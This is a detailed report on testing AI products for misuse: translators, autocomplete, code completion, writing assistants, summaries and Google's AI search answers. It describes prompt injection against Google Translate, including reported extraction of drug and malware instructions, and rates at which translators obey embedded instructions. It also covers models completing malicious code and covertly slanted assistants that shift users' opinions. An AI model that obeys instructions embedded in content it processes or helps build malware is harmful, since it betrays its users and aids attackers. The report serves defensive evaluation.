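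Several people independently saw Translate follow instructions in text it should only have translated, so that behavior is well established. The evidence that it produced dangerous material is much weaker. The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reports that Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous X user known for getting past AI safeguards, obtained instructions for making drugs and malware. The claim rests on Pliny's posts and screenshots, and Haines relies on the same source. Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* concluded that the bug didn't seem to cause any real harm.

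The screenshots may well be genuine, but they don't show whether the instructions would work, how many attempts it took to get them, or whether the Gemini app would have refused the same requests. Without that last comparison, nobody can tell whether Translate had weaker safeguards than Google's chatbot.

People also asked Translate what it was. Its answers described it as a large language model trained by Google, and The Decoder reports that they named Gemini 1.5 Pro. But they also described it as a teacher, and a question about its hair colour returned a template with the colour left blank. Answers like these aren't reliable enough for a tester to identify the model behind a feature.

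Google hadn't commented publicly when Android Authority and Android Central covered the incident, and no later public statement was found as of 5 December 2026. The LessWrong writer considered reporting the problem to Google but decided against it, partly because Google's AI bug bounty excludes prompt injection.

That writer didn't test document translation, website translation or the API. Website translation may matter most, because someone could plant instructions in a page to change the translation every visitor reads, although this would be an attack on users rather than misuse.

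### How often translators follow embedded instructions

Researchers had built a test for this behaviour more than a year before the incident. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, gave translation systems questions to translate. In some versions, they added text designed to make the system answer the question instead of translating it. GPT-4o mini then judged whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else.

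| Type of system | Answers with no added text | Answers after a direct instruction | Answers after a more elaborate attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models | 6% | 46% | 39% |
| Language models trained further for translation | 6% | 26% | 31% |
| Commercial online translators | 7% | 14% | 32% |

The first column shows the baseline: the judge classed 6% or 7% of outputs as answers even when nobody had tried to interfere. The online translators' 14% is therefore only about 7 points above their baseline. They did much better than general-purpose models against the direct instruction, but most of that lead disappeared in the more elaborate attempt, so a translator that passes a simple check could still fail a more elaborate one.

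The results don't show how any particular product behaves today, because they are two years old and the four online services are anonymous. The test also used harmless questions to measure whether a system keeps translating, so it doesn't show whether a system that stops translating will give harmful help.

Its design is worth copying, though. One of its measures checks whether the output ends in a question mark, since a translated question should still be a question. This check will miss some failures, but it takes very little compute to run on thousands of outputs.

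### Fraud and propaganda across languages

Criminals and propagandists use language models to translate. In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported that people running influence operations had used Gemini to translate messages and adapt them for local audiences. The following month, OpenAI reported banning accounts used to translate and write comments for a romance scam apparently based in Cambodia.

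Both reports are nearly two years old and cover general-purpose models. Threat reports probably also undercount misuse of translators, because people can often use them without logging in.

It is harder to say how much a modern translator helps scammers, who could translate their messages long before language models existed. But Google built Advanced mode to handle idioms and conversational language better, and better translation removes the clumsy wording that can reveal a fake message from "your bank". Companies are unlikely to make their translations worse to prevent this, so a useful safeguard is more likely to involve monitoring for signs of fraud, such as one account translating the same payment request into 20 languages.

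Live speech translation could make more of a difference, because it would let a fraudster hold a phone conversation in a language he doesn't speak. OpenAI charges $0.034 a minute for GPT-Realtime-Translate, which translates from more than 70 languages into 13. An hour-long call would cost about $2, which is too little to deter anyone. OpenAI's policies do prohibit using its services for spam or deception.

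### Why "added toxicity" measures something else

Machine translation has an older safety measure called added toxicity, which counts toxic language that appears in a translation but not in the original. For example, translating "my neighbour is deaf" with a slur for deaf people would count as added toxicity. Meta used the measure for No Language Left Behind (NLLB), its 2022 project to translate about 200 languages, and later for its Seamless speech translation models.

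Added toxicity is a serious error because the user may send the translated sentence without knowing what it contains. But it happens to people who meant no harm, and measuring it detects almost no misuse. An accurate translation of a death threat gets a perfect score because it adds no toxicity. So does a persuasive translation of a scam message, which probably contains no toxic words in either language.

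Chu and colleagues rated how closely each harmful output followed the user's text on a scale from 1 to 5, and harmful translations averaged 4.94. A test for added toxicity would probably have passed most of them, though it is still worth running on a translator as a quality check.

### What Google and OpenAI have published about live translation

Google has published two cards covering Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, which translates speech in Google Translate. The table compares them with OpenAI's launch post for GPT-Realtime-Translate.

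| | Google's card, June 2026 | Google's card, August 2026 | OpenAI's launch post, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Live Translate | Live Translate and two transcription models | Translation, transcription and conversation models |
| Performance testing | Methods for quality, delay and natural-sounding speech | A reference to a separate page | No translation scores |
| Safety testing | Automated and human evaluations | Automated and human evaluations, plus red teaming | None described |
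| Safety scores | None | None | None |
| Basis for judging severe risks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash | Not discussed |

Google DeepMind's June card gives far more detail on performance than on safety. Google measured how long the translation took to start and how far each translated word lagged behind the original, and used an automatic tool to find and classify translation errors. It reports that staff evaluated the final model against its safety policies, but not what they asked the model to translate or how often it failed. Google ran the performance tests through an API, so even those don't measure the Google Translate app.

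The August card adds that Google carried out red teaming. This is an improvement, but the statement refers to "Gemini 3.5 Audio", Google DeepMind's collective name for Live Translate and the two transcription models, so the red teamers may have attacked all three or concentrated on one. The card also doesn't specify whether they tried to get the model to give harmful answers, follow embedded instructions or translate fraudulent calls.

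Both cards indicate that Google carried over its assessment of severe risks from other models. It relied on its tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro and, in August, also on its tests of 3.7 Flash.

For other harms, the cards justify at most a "stated test" label for the Live Translate model. Speech translation in the Google Translate app keeps the "no statement" label because neither card describes a safety test of the app.

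OpenAI's launch post for GPT-Realtime-Translate describes a safeguard but no safety test. Classifiers monitor sessions in the Realtime API and can halt a conversation that breaks OpenAI's rules on harmful content. That could stop some abuse, but a translator also has to handle harmful words from people who need help. Halting a session would be a serious failure if a woman were using it to tell the police what her husband had threatened to do. The record for this model should read: "No published safety result was found in the launch post of May 2026, checked on 5 December 2026." The tester should then look for a separate system card.

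### Why multilingual safety tests don't cover translators

Multilingual safety tests usually give a chatbot harmful requests in several languages and check whether it still refuses. A good result in Japanese is evidence about how the chatbot answers Japanese speakers, but it is little evidence about how a translation tool handles a Japanese document it is asked to translate into English.

In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The brief describes translation as a way for attackers to disguise a request and for testers to turn English prompts into other languages, but it doesn't discuss translation as a product that needs testing.

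Some of its advice still applies. It recommends testing the model and the deployed product separately, because a failure in another language could come from either the model or the filters around it. It also recommends measuring how much a model helps a user beyond what they could get elsewhere. For a translation feature, the obvious baseline is an older translation service.

The brief also describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in which testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Automated judges disagreed materially with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. A tester who relied on one judge for every language could therefore mistake the judge's weaknesses for differences between translators.

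### What an adequate test would contain

The test should report a separate result for each of these parts:

1. **Faithful translation.** Enter threats, scam messages and propaganda that a victim, moderator or journalist might need to understand. Count refusals, softened wording and missing passages as failures. Vary the groups that the texts attack.
2. **Texts the company has decided to block.** Get the policy first, then use both short texts and long documents. Ask the company's chatbot to translate the same texts for comparison.
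3. **Staying on task.** Add harmless instructions to ordinary text and count how often the translator obeys them. Run the same text without the instructions to find the baseline.
4. **Harmful help.** If the translator obeys harmless instructions, try the harmful aims from the matched test. Count a failure only when the output contains harmful help that wasn't in the source, and compare the rate with the chatbot's.
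5. **Deception across languages.** Have native speakers rate how convincing the translated scams and propaganda are, with translations from an older service mixed in. This measures how much the new translator adds, so it has no natural pass mark.

Before starting, the tester has to confirm which translator is running, because repeated attempts won't help if the account doesn't have the affected mode. The tester should record the mode, device, country, account and language settings for every attempt, and test both directions of each language pair.

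Native speakers should check a sample of the automated judge's decisions in every language. They should also check translations of harmless text for added toxicity and report any they find separately, as an error.

An outside tester should leave tests with weapons texts to the company. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sending sensitive test material through translation services can leak it, and testing a translator requires sending it the material. Scam messages carry much less of this risk and are closer to what criminals are likely to translate. With the company's agreement, the tester could also translate one scam message into many languages from a single account and record whether anyone notices.

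## Testing autocomplete, writing assistants and summaries

Autocomplete continues text that someone has started, a writing assistant drafts or rewrites it, and a summariser shortens it. None of them has to reply to the user, so counting refusals is as unhelpful here as in translation. They differ widely in how much harm they could do, since a keyboard suggests a few words at a time while a drafting tool can write a whole blackmail letter.

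### From fixed replies to free text

The first suggestion systems limited harm mainly by limiting what they could suggest. Google's Smart Reply offered a few short answers to an email, any of which people could send with one tap. A neural network ranked the possible answers but could choose only from a list Google had prepared in advance (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016, *Smart Reply*). To build the list, Google started with a few million of the sentences people used most often in emails and grouped them by meaning.

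Google needed the list because the network had learned from real emails and might otherwise have suggested replies such as "Leave me alone" or "thanks hon!", which a ban on swear words would not have blocked.

The system built each answer word by word and dropped any beginning that didn't match an answer on the list, so users could see only listed answers. This lets a company search every possible output for problems before release, which is impossible for a chatbot. But the company can't check in advance how each answer will fit each email. "Sounds good!" looks harmless on a list but would be a terrible reply to a friend who has written about ending his life. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a later version in which Google still used a fixed set of answers.

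Smart Compose continues a sentence while the user types it, so it couldn't choose from a list of prewritten suggestions. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that Google trained on about 8 billion English emails. The system could drop offensive words while composing a suggestion, and it showed a suggestion only when the model was confident enough. Testing also revealed a gender bias that a list of offensive words would not catch. After a sentence about meeting an investor, the model suggested "Did you want to meet him", but after one about meeting a nurse, it suggested "her". Google then removed every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun.

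This fix is crude because it also removes correct suggestions, but it is easy to check, since a single "he" or "she" would show that it had failed. Smart Compose is rated "published result" for gender bias because Google described a failure it found in the feature's own models. However, the finding is seven years old and does not concern misuse.

The 2019 version also combined the main model with a small one for each user, trained on that user's sent emails, so two testers could get different suggestions after typing the same words. Tests of a personalised feature should therefore use both a new account and one with past activity.

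Google bases its autocomplete predictions on searches people have made, and adds some words and phrases from patterns across the web. Automated systems try to block predictions that are violent, hateful, sexually explicit or dangerous, and staff remove any others they find that break the rules, along with close variants. Some rules apply only to autocomplete, such as those against predictions that appear to take a position on a politician or that link a named person with disparaging terms.

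Testers can use these rules to define a failure, but as of 5 December 2026, no published result was found on how often Google's predictions break them. Blocking a prediction hardly slows down people who already have the search in mind, since they can still type the whole query. It mostly helps by not suggesting the search to people who would not otherwise have thought of it.

When a model writes free text, a company can check only a sample of what it might suggest. A harmful suggestion may also contain no offensive words. For example, a fake message from a bank naturally ends with a polite request to confirm some details, which a filter for offensive language would let through.

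### Scoring blank suggestions

A test of autocomplete can pair each opening of a threat, insult or scam message with a harmless opening of the same length and style. Suppose the feature makes a suggestion for 40% of the harmless openings and 10% of the harmful ones. It then withholds an estimated three-quarters of the suggestions it would normally make, or 30 out of every 40. Counting every blank as a refusal would give a misleading refusal rate of 90%, because the feature also stays blank for 60% of the harmless openings. A safeguard may not account for all of the reduction, since the model may have seen fewer threats than ordinary sentences in training and be less confident about how they continue.

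The tester should also accept several suggestions in a row, because a feature that offers four words at a time can still produce a paragraph. The score should cover only the words the feature added.

As of 5 December 2026, we had found no published misuse results for typed suggestions in Gmail or Gboard, so we grade both "no statement". A tester should change the grade if Google confirms it has tested them.

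### TikTok's search suggestions

Outside testers have found serious failures in search suggestions. In 2025, the campaign group Global Witness created seven TikTok accounts in the UK that supposedly belonged to 13-year-olds, using factory-reset phones with no search history. Nicolaci da Costa reports in *TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds toward pornographic content, report says* that three of the accounts received sexualised suggestions the first time the tester clicked the search bar. TikTok showed pornographic content to all seven after a few clicks.

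Global Witness first noticed the problem in April, during other research, and told TikTok, which said it had taken immediate action. The group tried again with four accounts in late July and early August, according to the BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*. It turned on "restricted mode", which is supposed to hide sexually suggestive material, and still found sexual suggestions without typing a search. TikTok then said it had removed content and improved its suggestion feature.

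The second round is the most useful part of the test because it checked a company's claim that it had fixed a problem. Seven accounts are enough to rule out a rare fault. If only 65% of such accounts could reach pornography this way, all seven would do so about 5% of the time. This assumes that the seven were typical of new accounts and that the testers clicked on what a teenager might. In a separate test, People vs Big Tech's *TikTok’s parental controls fail to protect children* found that new accounts registered as 13-year-olds also received suggestions promoting self-harm, eating disorders and suicide.

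The published information does not show whether a language model was involved. Annabell, Gorwa and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok Search Recommendations*, found that TikTok tells video creators it generates recommendations with AI, using factors such as viewers' comments and what people search for after watching. That could describe a language model writing new phrases or a simpler system ranking phrases that people have already typed. Global Witness's findings are therefore strong evidence about TikTok's suggestions but very weak evidence about language models.

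They also concern harm to the user rather than misuse. But people could misuse a feature like this without typing anything into the search box. During the 2024 Super Bowl, TikTok users repeatedly posted comments about two Palestinian journalists on unrelated videos, and TikTok began recommending a search with the journalists' names. The users wanted to draw attention to the journalists' work, but bullies could try the same thing with a classmate's name.

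A filter may also miss suggestions that are cruel only in context. Annabell and colleagues found "Nikkie as a boy" recommended on videos by NikkieTutorials, a trans influencer. None of those words would look suspicious in a list, so a tester has to judge each suggestion together with the video where it appeared.

As of 5 December 2026, we had found no published misuse result from TikTok for its search suggestions, so the grade is "no statement". The grade covers only what the developer has published, so the outside tests don't change it, but they belong beside it in the record.

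### Code completion

When a programmer pauses, the code editor sends the model the code around the cursor, often with parts of other open files. The model returns code that is likely to fit there, and the editor shows it in grey. The programmer can press Tab to accept it or keep typing. The programmer hasn't asked a question, and there is no natural place for a refusal, because a sentence declining to help would appear in the middle of the program.

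Similar features complete ordinary prose. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, can continue the description of a pull request (a proposed change to a project). GitHub says the suggestion draws on the request's title, parts of the changed code and the titles of other requests the user has recently viewed. Other people may have written some of this material, so a test should cover prompt injection as well as misuse.

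GitHub describes five checks on Copilot's output:

- toxic language
- relevance
- code quality
- unique identifiers
- matches with public code, an optional check on suggestions longer than about 150 characters

Copilot shortens or discards any suggestion that fails one of these checks. Only the first check is clearly about harmful content, and malware needn't contain toxic language. GitHub also defines a broader content filter, which scans prompts and responses for "harmful, offensive, or insecure content". This filter may treat malware as harmful, but a tester would have to try generating some to find out.

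GitHub has published more about Copilot Chat. It says that it red-teams the product to understand and improve its safety, and that filters check both the input and the output, so Copilot Chat is rated "stated test". Another part of the documentation is worded more weakly, saying that Chat "may include" a content filter "at times". Organisations can also connect Copilot Chat to models from other suppliers, so the test may not cover the version a particular programmer uses.

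We found no published misuse test results for inline suggestions as of 5 December 2026. The grade is "no statement" unless GitHub confirms that its red teaming included this feature, because describing filters is not the same as stating that anyone tested them.

### Insecure code and malicious code

Meta's CyberSecEval, a set of security tests first released in December 2023, scores code completion separately from writing code on instruction. Meta searched open-source projects for code with known kinds of weakness. In the completion test, the model receives the lines just before the weakness and continues them. In the instruction test, it receives a plain-language request for code that does the same job. A program then checks the model's code for weaknesses. In Meta's first results, the models wrote insecure code about 30% of the time.

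Both versions of each item come from the same piece of code, which makes this a good model for a matched test. But it measures whether code is insecure, and misuse testers need to know whether code is malicious. Insecure code has a flaw the programmer didn't want, such as one that lets strangers read a customer database, while malicious code is written to hurt someone. Well-written ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, might have no security flaws and get a perfect score.

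The first version of CyberSecEval also tested whether models would help with cyberattacks, but it used natural-language requests. Its completion tests measured accidental flaws in code, so neither part measures whether autocomplete will finish a piece of malware.

Researchers have studied insecure code extensively. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 149 papers on the security of AI tools for code and found that models may write code that passes functional tests but is insecure. Some studies also found that asking a model to refine its code repeatedly made the vulnerabilities worse. A company should take this seriously before it uses such code, but a low rate of insecure suggestions wouldn't show that its code editor gives criminals no help. The evidence on malicious completion is more worrying, since in RMCBench models refused to complete malicious code much less often than they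 refused requests made in words.

A tester could give the editor partly written malicious programs, each paired with a harmless program that uses similar operations. Backup software and ransomware both encrypt files, so a filter that blocked all encryption would also block ordinary programmers' work. The score should depend on what the completion adds, so that supplying the missing part that makes the malware work counts as a serious failure and finishing a line that prints a message counts as trivial. These tests should run in the released editor with its filters active. An outside tester should use incomplete programs that couldn't do any damage and agree with the company in advance on how to store the results.

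### Writing assistants and summaries

Writing assistants do several jobs that need different tests. Drafting from a short instruction is close to chat, so the tester can use the chatbot's test items with few changes, and the chatbot's refusal rate is reasonable evidence of what to expect. When the assistant rewrites text the user supplies, such as a clumsy scam letter, the polished version may fool more people even though it adds no new facts. The tester can measure this by having people rate how convincing the original and the rewrite are without knowing which is which.

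Summaries usually start with text the user didn't write, and a person who receives a threatening email needs an accurate summary as much as an accurate translation. Tests should count a summary as a failure if it omits a threat, adds one, or presents an allegation as fact.

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Grammarly have published little about testing their writing assistants for misuse. As of 5 December 2026, we had found no published results of misuse testing for Apple's Writing Tools, Google's Help me write, Copilot in Word and Outlook, or Grammarly, so all of them start with the grade "no statement".

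A tester may find evidence outside the system cards that raises some of these grades. For Copilot, Microsoft's transparency notes are a better source than a document about the underlying model, because they cover the product itself. The company behind Grammarly renamed itself Superhuman in 2025, so a search should include both names. Word and Outlook need separate grades because Copilot mostly works on the user's own documents in Word but also reads messages from strangers in Outlook.

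Apple has published a test result for summaries, but not for misuse. When it introduced the models behind Apple Intelligence in June 2024, it described adapters, small additions that each prepare a model for one task. Apple reported that in more than 99% of test cases designed to make its summarisation adapter amplify sensitive content, the adapter did not do so. It also acknowledged that summaries sometimes left out important details. For sensitive content, this counts as a "published result" for the model with its adapter, but not quite for the finished feature, which also decides which notifications to combine and how to show them.

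### The false BBC headline

In December 2024, Apple Intelligence combined several BBC notifications on an iPhone into one summary under the BBC's name. The summary included a false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The other stories were summarised correctly, but the BBC had never reported that Mangione shot himself, and it complained to Apple.

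The mistake didn't involve misuse, but it shows why a high score on one kind of harm doesn't show that a feature is safe overall. Apple's 99% figure measured whether summaries amplified sensitive content in the original text. This summary invented an event, which a test for amplification could easily miss. The error also appeared in a summary of several notifications, so a tester who summarised one message at a time might never have seen anything like it.

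In January 2025, Apple turned off summaries for news and entertainment apps and began to show other notification summaries in italics to distinguish them from the original text. Later that year, it brought news summaries back as an option, with a warning that they might change the meaning of headlines. Turning the feature off prevented further false headlines. The warning is a much weaker safeguard, because people have to open the app to check a summary, and they read notifications to avoid doing that.

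Apple has also updated its models since 2024, so the 99% figure is poor evidence about today's summaries. Searches up to 5 December 2026 found no published matched test of Apple Intelligence from that year. Notification summaries are also graded "no statement" for misuse.

A new test of summaries could use real bundles of notifications from news, messages and email. People would list the factual claims in each summary and check them against the originals. To test for misuse, the tester could include messages worded to make the summary mislead the recipient. For example, a fraudster might want a suspicious payment request to look routine. The tester should report these results separately from accidental errors.

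### Suggestions that shift opinions

A writing assistant can also influence the person using it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the US to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. A suggestion appeared about 1.5 seconds after the writer paused.

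People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for it, and an assistant critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task moved towards the assistant's view.

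Their answers to a later survey also changed. In the control group, 35% said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The average shifts were 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, which researchers would usually call small. Most participants considered the suggestions balanced. Among people who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% noticed that it was one-sided.

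Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions before the task, so they couldn't measure how far each person had moved. A follow-up study in *Science Advances*, published in March 2026 by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, fixed this. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes its two experiments:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
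|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Topic | Standardised tests in education | The death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
| Main comparison | People who wrote without suggestions | Each person's own view weeks earlier |
| Result | A shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale | A shift towards the assistant's view, with none in the control group |
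| Additional test | A plain list of the same arguments had less effect | Warnings before or after writing didn't reduce the shift |

About 30% of people in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, but the shift appeared among them too. Roughly three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The warnings' failure matters to companies because a notice is one of the cheapest safeguards they could add.

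Interviews suggest how the influence might work. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, showed 19 people replays of their writing sessions and asked what they had been thinking. Suggestions often appeared before the writers had worked out their own ideas, so they began judging the assistant's ideas instead. They still felt in full control because they could edit anything. The team also analysed 1,291 sessions and found that topics the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after accounting for text people had accepted directly.

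### How much of this would happen in ordinary use

These experiments probably overstate how much a slanted assistant affects most people. The researchers made the assistant strongly biased and asked everyone to write about a disputed topic they had chosen, whereas most emails are about other things.

A large field experiment on chatbots supports this doubt. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. With some participants, the chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject arose naturally. After eight weeks, these participants' views had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from no effect. A single conversation that openly tried to persuade people moved views by 0.36 standard deviations.

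The hidden approach had little effect partly because the subject rarely came up. Even after Velez and colleagues added features to encourage conversations about economics, 40% of the people in that group never had one that mentioned basic income. Inline suggestions might be less limited by this problem because the user has already chosen the subject. A slanted assistant could therefore have more effect where people go to express opinions, such as a comment box or a form for writing to a politician. As of 5 December 2026, no published field experiment testing this with inline suggestions was found.

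### Testing for a slant

Refusal tests can't detect this kind of influence because nobody makes a harmful request and no single suggestion has to be harmful. A sentence about how social media helps families stay in touch should pass any filter. The problem appears only when the assistant offers that side of the argument much more often than the other. The company itself might be responsible, or an employer who has added instructions to the product, so monitoring the user's account wouldn't help.

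A test would have to measure the pattern across many suggestions. The tester could write 400 neutral openings on one disputed question, collect a suggestion for each, and have people label which side each suggestion supports without knowing which product it came from. If 240 suggestions favoured the same side, that would be 60%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 65%. As in a matched test, the openings have to be independent of one another.

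Openings that already take a side reveal less about the model, because its suggestions tend to follow the writer's view. When Jakesch and colleagues checked their assistants, 86% of the sentences suggested in full supported the intended view, compared with 62% of those the participant had begun.

An even split isn't always the right target. An assistant that equally supported both sides on whether vaccines cause autism would mislead people, so on questions like that the tester should check accuracy instead. On questions of value, such as the death penalty, it helps to run the same openings through the underlying model without the product's instructions. If the model is balanced and the writing assistant is not, the company should look for the cause in its own instructions or further training. As of 5 December 2026, no published result of such a comparison was found for a released writing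 assistant.

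## Testing AI answers in search results

Google Search has two features that answer queries with AI-generated text. AI Overviews are summaries that appear automatically above the links for some searches. AI Mode is a separate tab that works much like a chatbot and keeps track of earlier questions. Since May 2026, a box below each Overview has let users ask a follow-up question, which takes them into AI Mode. Testers still need to test each feature separately, because the two can respond very differently to the same query.

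### How Google produces an answer

Both features combine a search engine with a language model. The search engine finds pages that match the query, and a customised Gemini model writes an answer from them. Google's systems also decide whether to show an AI answer at all. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes safeguards at each stage:

| Stage | Safeguards | Result when they work |
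|---|---|---|
| Reading the query | Detecting signs of self-harm or a search for explicit content | Links or an existing feature, such as a crisis support box |
| Finding pages | Ranking, spam filters and stricter standards for sources on health and money | More reliable sources |
| Writing the answer | Training AI Mode to make statements that its sources support | Fewer invented facts |
| Showing the answer | SafeSearch (a filter for explicit content), content policies and limits on dangerous topics | No harmful content, and sometimes no AI answer |

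Google doesn't give the exact order of these checks, so it may reject some queries before the model writes anything. Checking the query helps most against a user who wants help doing something harmful. It does nothing against a fraudster who plants a false phone number on a web page, because the person searching asks an innocent question. Google has to catch the false number in the pages or in the answer.

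AI Mode runs several related searches for one question, so it may draw on different pages than an AI Overview does. Google expected AI Mode to answer far more queries than AI Overviews do, so testers should see fewer results that are only lists of links.

### When no AI answer appears

When a search returns no AI Overview, as when autocomplete suggests nothing, it is hard to tell why. A safeguard may have blocked the Overview, or Google's systems may have omitted it because a summary seemed unlikely to add much. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending US queries over 40 days in March and April. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all queries, 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other queries. They were also much less common on politically sensitive topics. Google doesn't publish the rules behind these differences.

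The wording of the searches can therefore decide a test's result. If a tester typed 100 harmful requests as a few keywords each, about 90 might return no AI Overview even if Google had no safeguards. Using full questions reduces this problem, and pairing each harmful question with a harmless one on a similar topic provides a baseline.

Testers also need to be sure which search feature produced an answer. *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reported in October that the AI Overviews label had disappeared from some Overviews on desktop computers, though it remained on phones. Xu and colleagues' software used that label to find Overviews, so a program that works the same way could now miss some.

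At least one safeguard on sources seems to work well. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) used the titles of 1,000 Reddit posts as Google searches, half of them from posts marked as unsuitable for work. Of those 500 titles, 190 produced an AI Overview, and none cited Reddit content with that marking. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.6%. Many of the titles looked like ordinary searches, so the result doesn't show how Google responds to someone openly looking for explicit material.

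### What Google's own testing missed

Google brought AI Overviews to everyone in the US in May 2024. Within weeks, people were sharing absurd answers about how many rocks to eat and how to make cheese stick to pizza with glue. Google responded that month in *AI Overviews*, saying it had tested the feature "extensively before launch". The tests included red teaming, samples of typical queries and a trial on a share of real searches.

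Typical queries were unlikely to reveal the bad answer about eating rocks, because almost nobody had asked about it. One of the few pages on the subject was satire, and the AI Overview repeated it. Google calls a topic with little reliable information on the web a data void. People who want harmful help may also ask unusual questions, so a misuse test needs queries that a sample of ordinary searches won't contain.

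Google made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and on advice from forums, and restricted the kinds of query that produce an Overview. It also warned that many of the screenshots were fake. Testers should repeat the query shown in a screenshot before relying on it, although a different answer may only mean Google has fixed the problem.

AI Overviews gets the grade "stated test" because Google names the feature in these statements and reports red-teaming it. Google has also described extensive testing of AI Mode, by trusted testers and through internal evaluations, but has not mentioned attempts to misuse it, so AI Mode's grade for misuse stays at "no statement". Both descriptions are old, and the models behind the features have since changed.

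Google published one figure in 2024. It found content that broke its policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. This figure reveals little about how Overviews handle harmful queries, because nearly all of the queries were presumably harmless. If one query in a million came from someone seeking harmful help, 7 million queries would include only seven of these, and a single violation among them would be a failure rate of about 14%. The figure also covers only the violations Google found.

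In January 2026, a Guardian investigation found misleading health information in Google's AI Overviews summaries. Gregory (2026) reported in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* that Google had since removed some of them. One had given normal ranges for liver tests without accounting for factors such as age and sex, so people with abnormal results might have thought they were healthy.

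Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that two searches about liver tests no longer produced an Overview. But variations of those searches still produced one, according to Storyboard18's account of The Guardian's findings. A retest after a fix should therefore include reworded queries as well as the original ones.

Warnings are another safeguard that testers need to check on the page itself. Google says AI Overviews tell people when to seek expert advice. Gregory's later investigation, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, found that the company was playing these warnings down. According to the Irish Examiner article of the same title, Google didn't deny that the warnings were missing when medical advice first appeared, or that they came below the Overview in smaller, lighter type.

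Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, ran 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care and found medical safeguards in only 11% of the AI Overviews. When a page also showed a featured snippet, which is an extract from a single website, the Overview and the snippet were inconsistent in 33% of cases.

This concerns accuracy, not misuse, but it matters a lot to patients. In November 2026, Liver UK (2026) joined other charities to ask the British government for safety standards for AI health information.

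### Common Sense Media's test with child accounts

The most useful outside comparison of the two features is *Google Search* (2026) by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families. Testers used accounts for children aged 11 and 15, with SafeSearch on, from 19 May to 1 July. They recorded more than 2,600 interactions and checked more than 2,100 cited sources. Results barely differed by age, so the published figures combine the two age groups.

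| Test plan | Interactions | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 652 | Both features often failed to direct people in crisis to help |
| Suitability for children | 502 | Both usually declined romantic attachment |
| Homework | 180 | AI Mode completed every assignment |
| History | 278 | 92% of answers were at least adequate, but 43% of repeated queries gave materially different answers |
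| Bias and fairness | 600 | About 80% of answers passed |
| Recent events | 280 | AI Overviews rejected about 50% of false premises, AI Mode about 80% |
| Synthetic media, such as deepfakes | 132 | Both gave instructions for making deepfakes |

The mental health tests give the clearest comparison. For each feature, the testers identified 214 prompts in which the user disclosed something serious enough to need a helpline or medical referral. The table shows how often each feature gave one.

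| Prompts | AI Overviews | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| All 214 that called for a referral | 58% | 77% |
| Suicidal statements | 71% if explicit, about 50% if indirect | 96% |
| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |
| Substance use | 63% | 77% |
| Mania | 11% | Not published |

The overall gap of 19 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% interval would be about 10 to 28 points if all the prompts were independent, but they weren't, because Common Sense Media often ran the same prompt or a variant several times. Even if each feature had faced only 54 different prompts, four times each, the interval would be about 2 to 36 points.

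The figures for individual topics are less certain. The stated prompt counts for psychosis, eating disorders, substance use and mania add up to 206, which would leave only eight of the 214 for suicide and all other topics. Some of these counts probably cover both features or include prompts that didn't call for a referral.

Counting referrals also doesn't show whether they were any use. Both features sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that had been disconnected since 2023.

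### One page with two levels of protection

The gap between AI Overviews and AI Mode matters because Google offers both on the same website, and a user can move between them with one click. A single score for "Google Search" would hide the gap. Common Sense Media requires a referral in 95% of clear crises, and AI Mode exceeded that with 96% on suicidal statements. Google Search still failed the suicide and self-harm category because of AI Overviews, which people see without choosing to.

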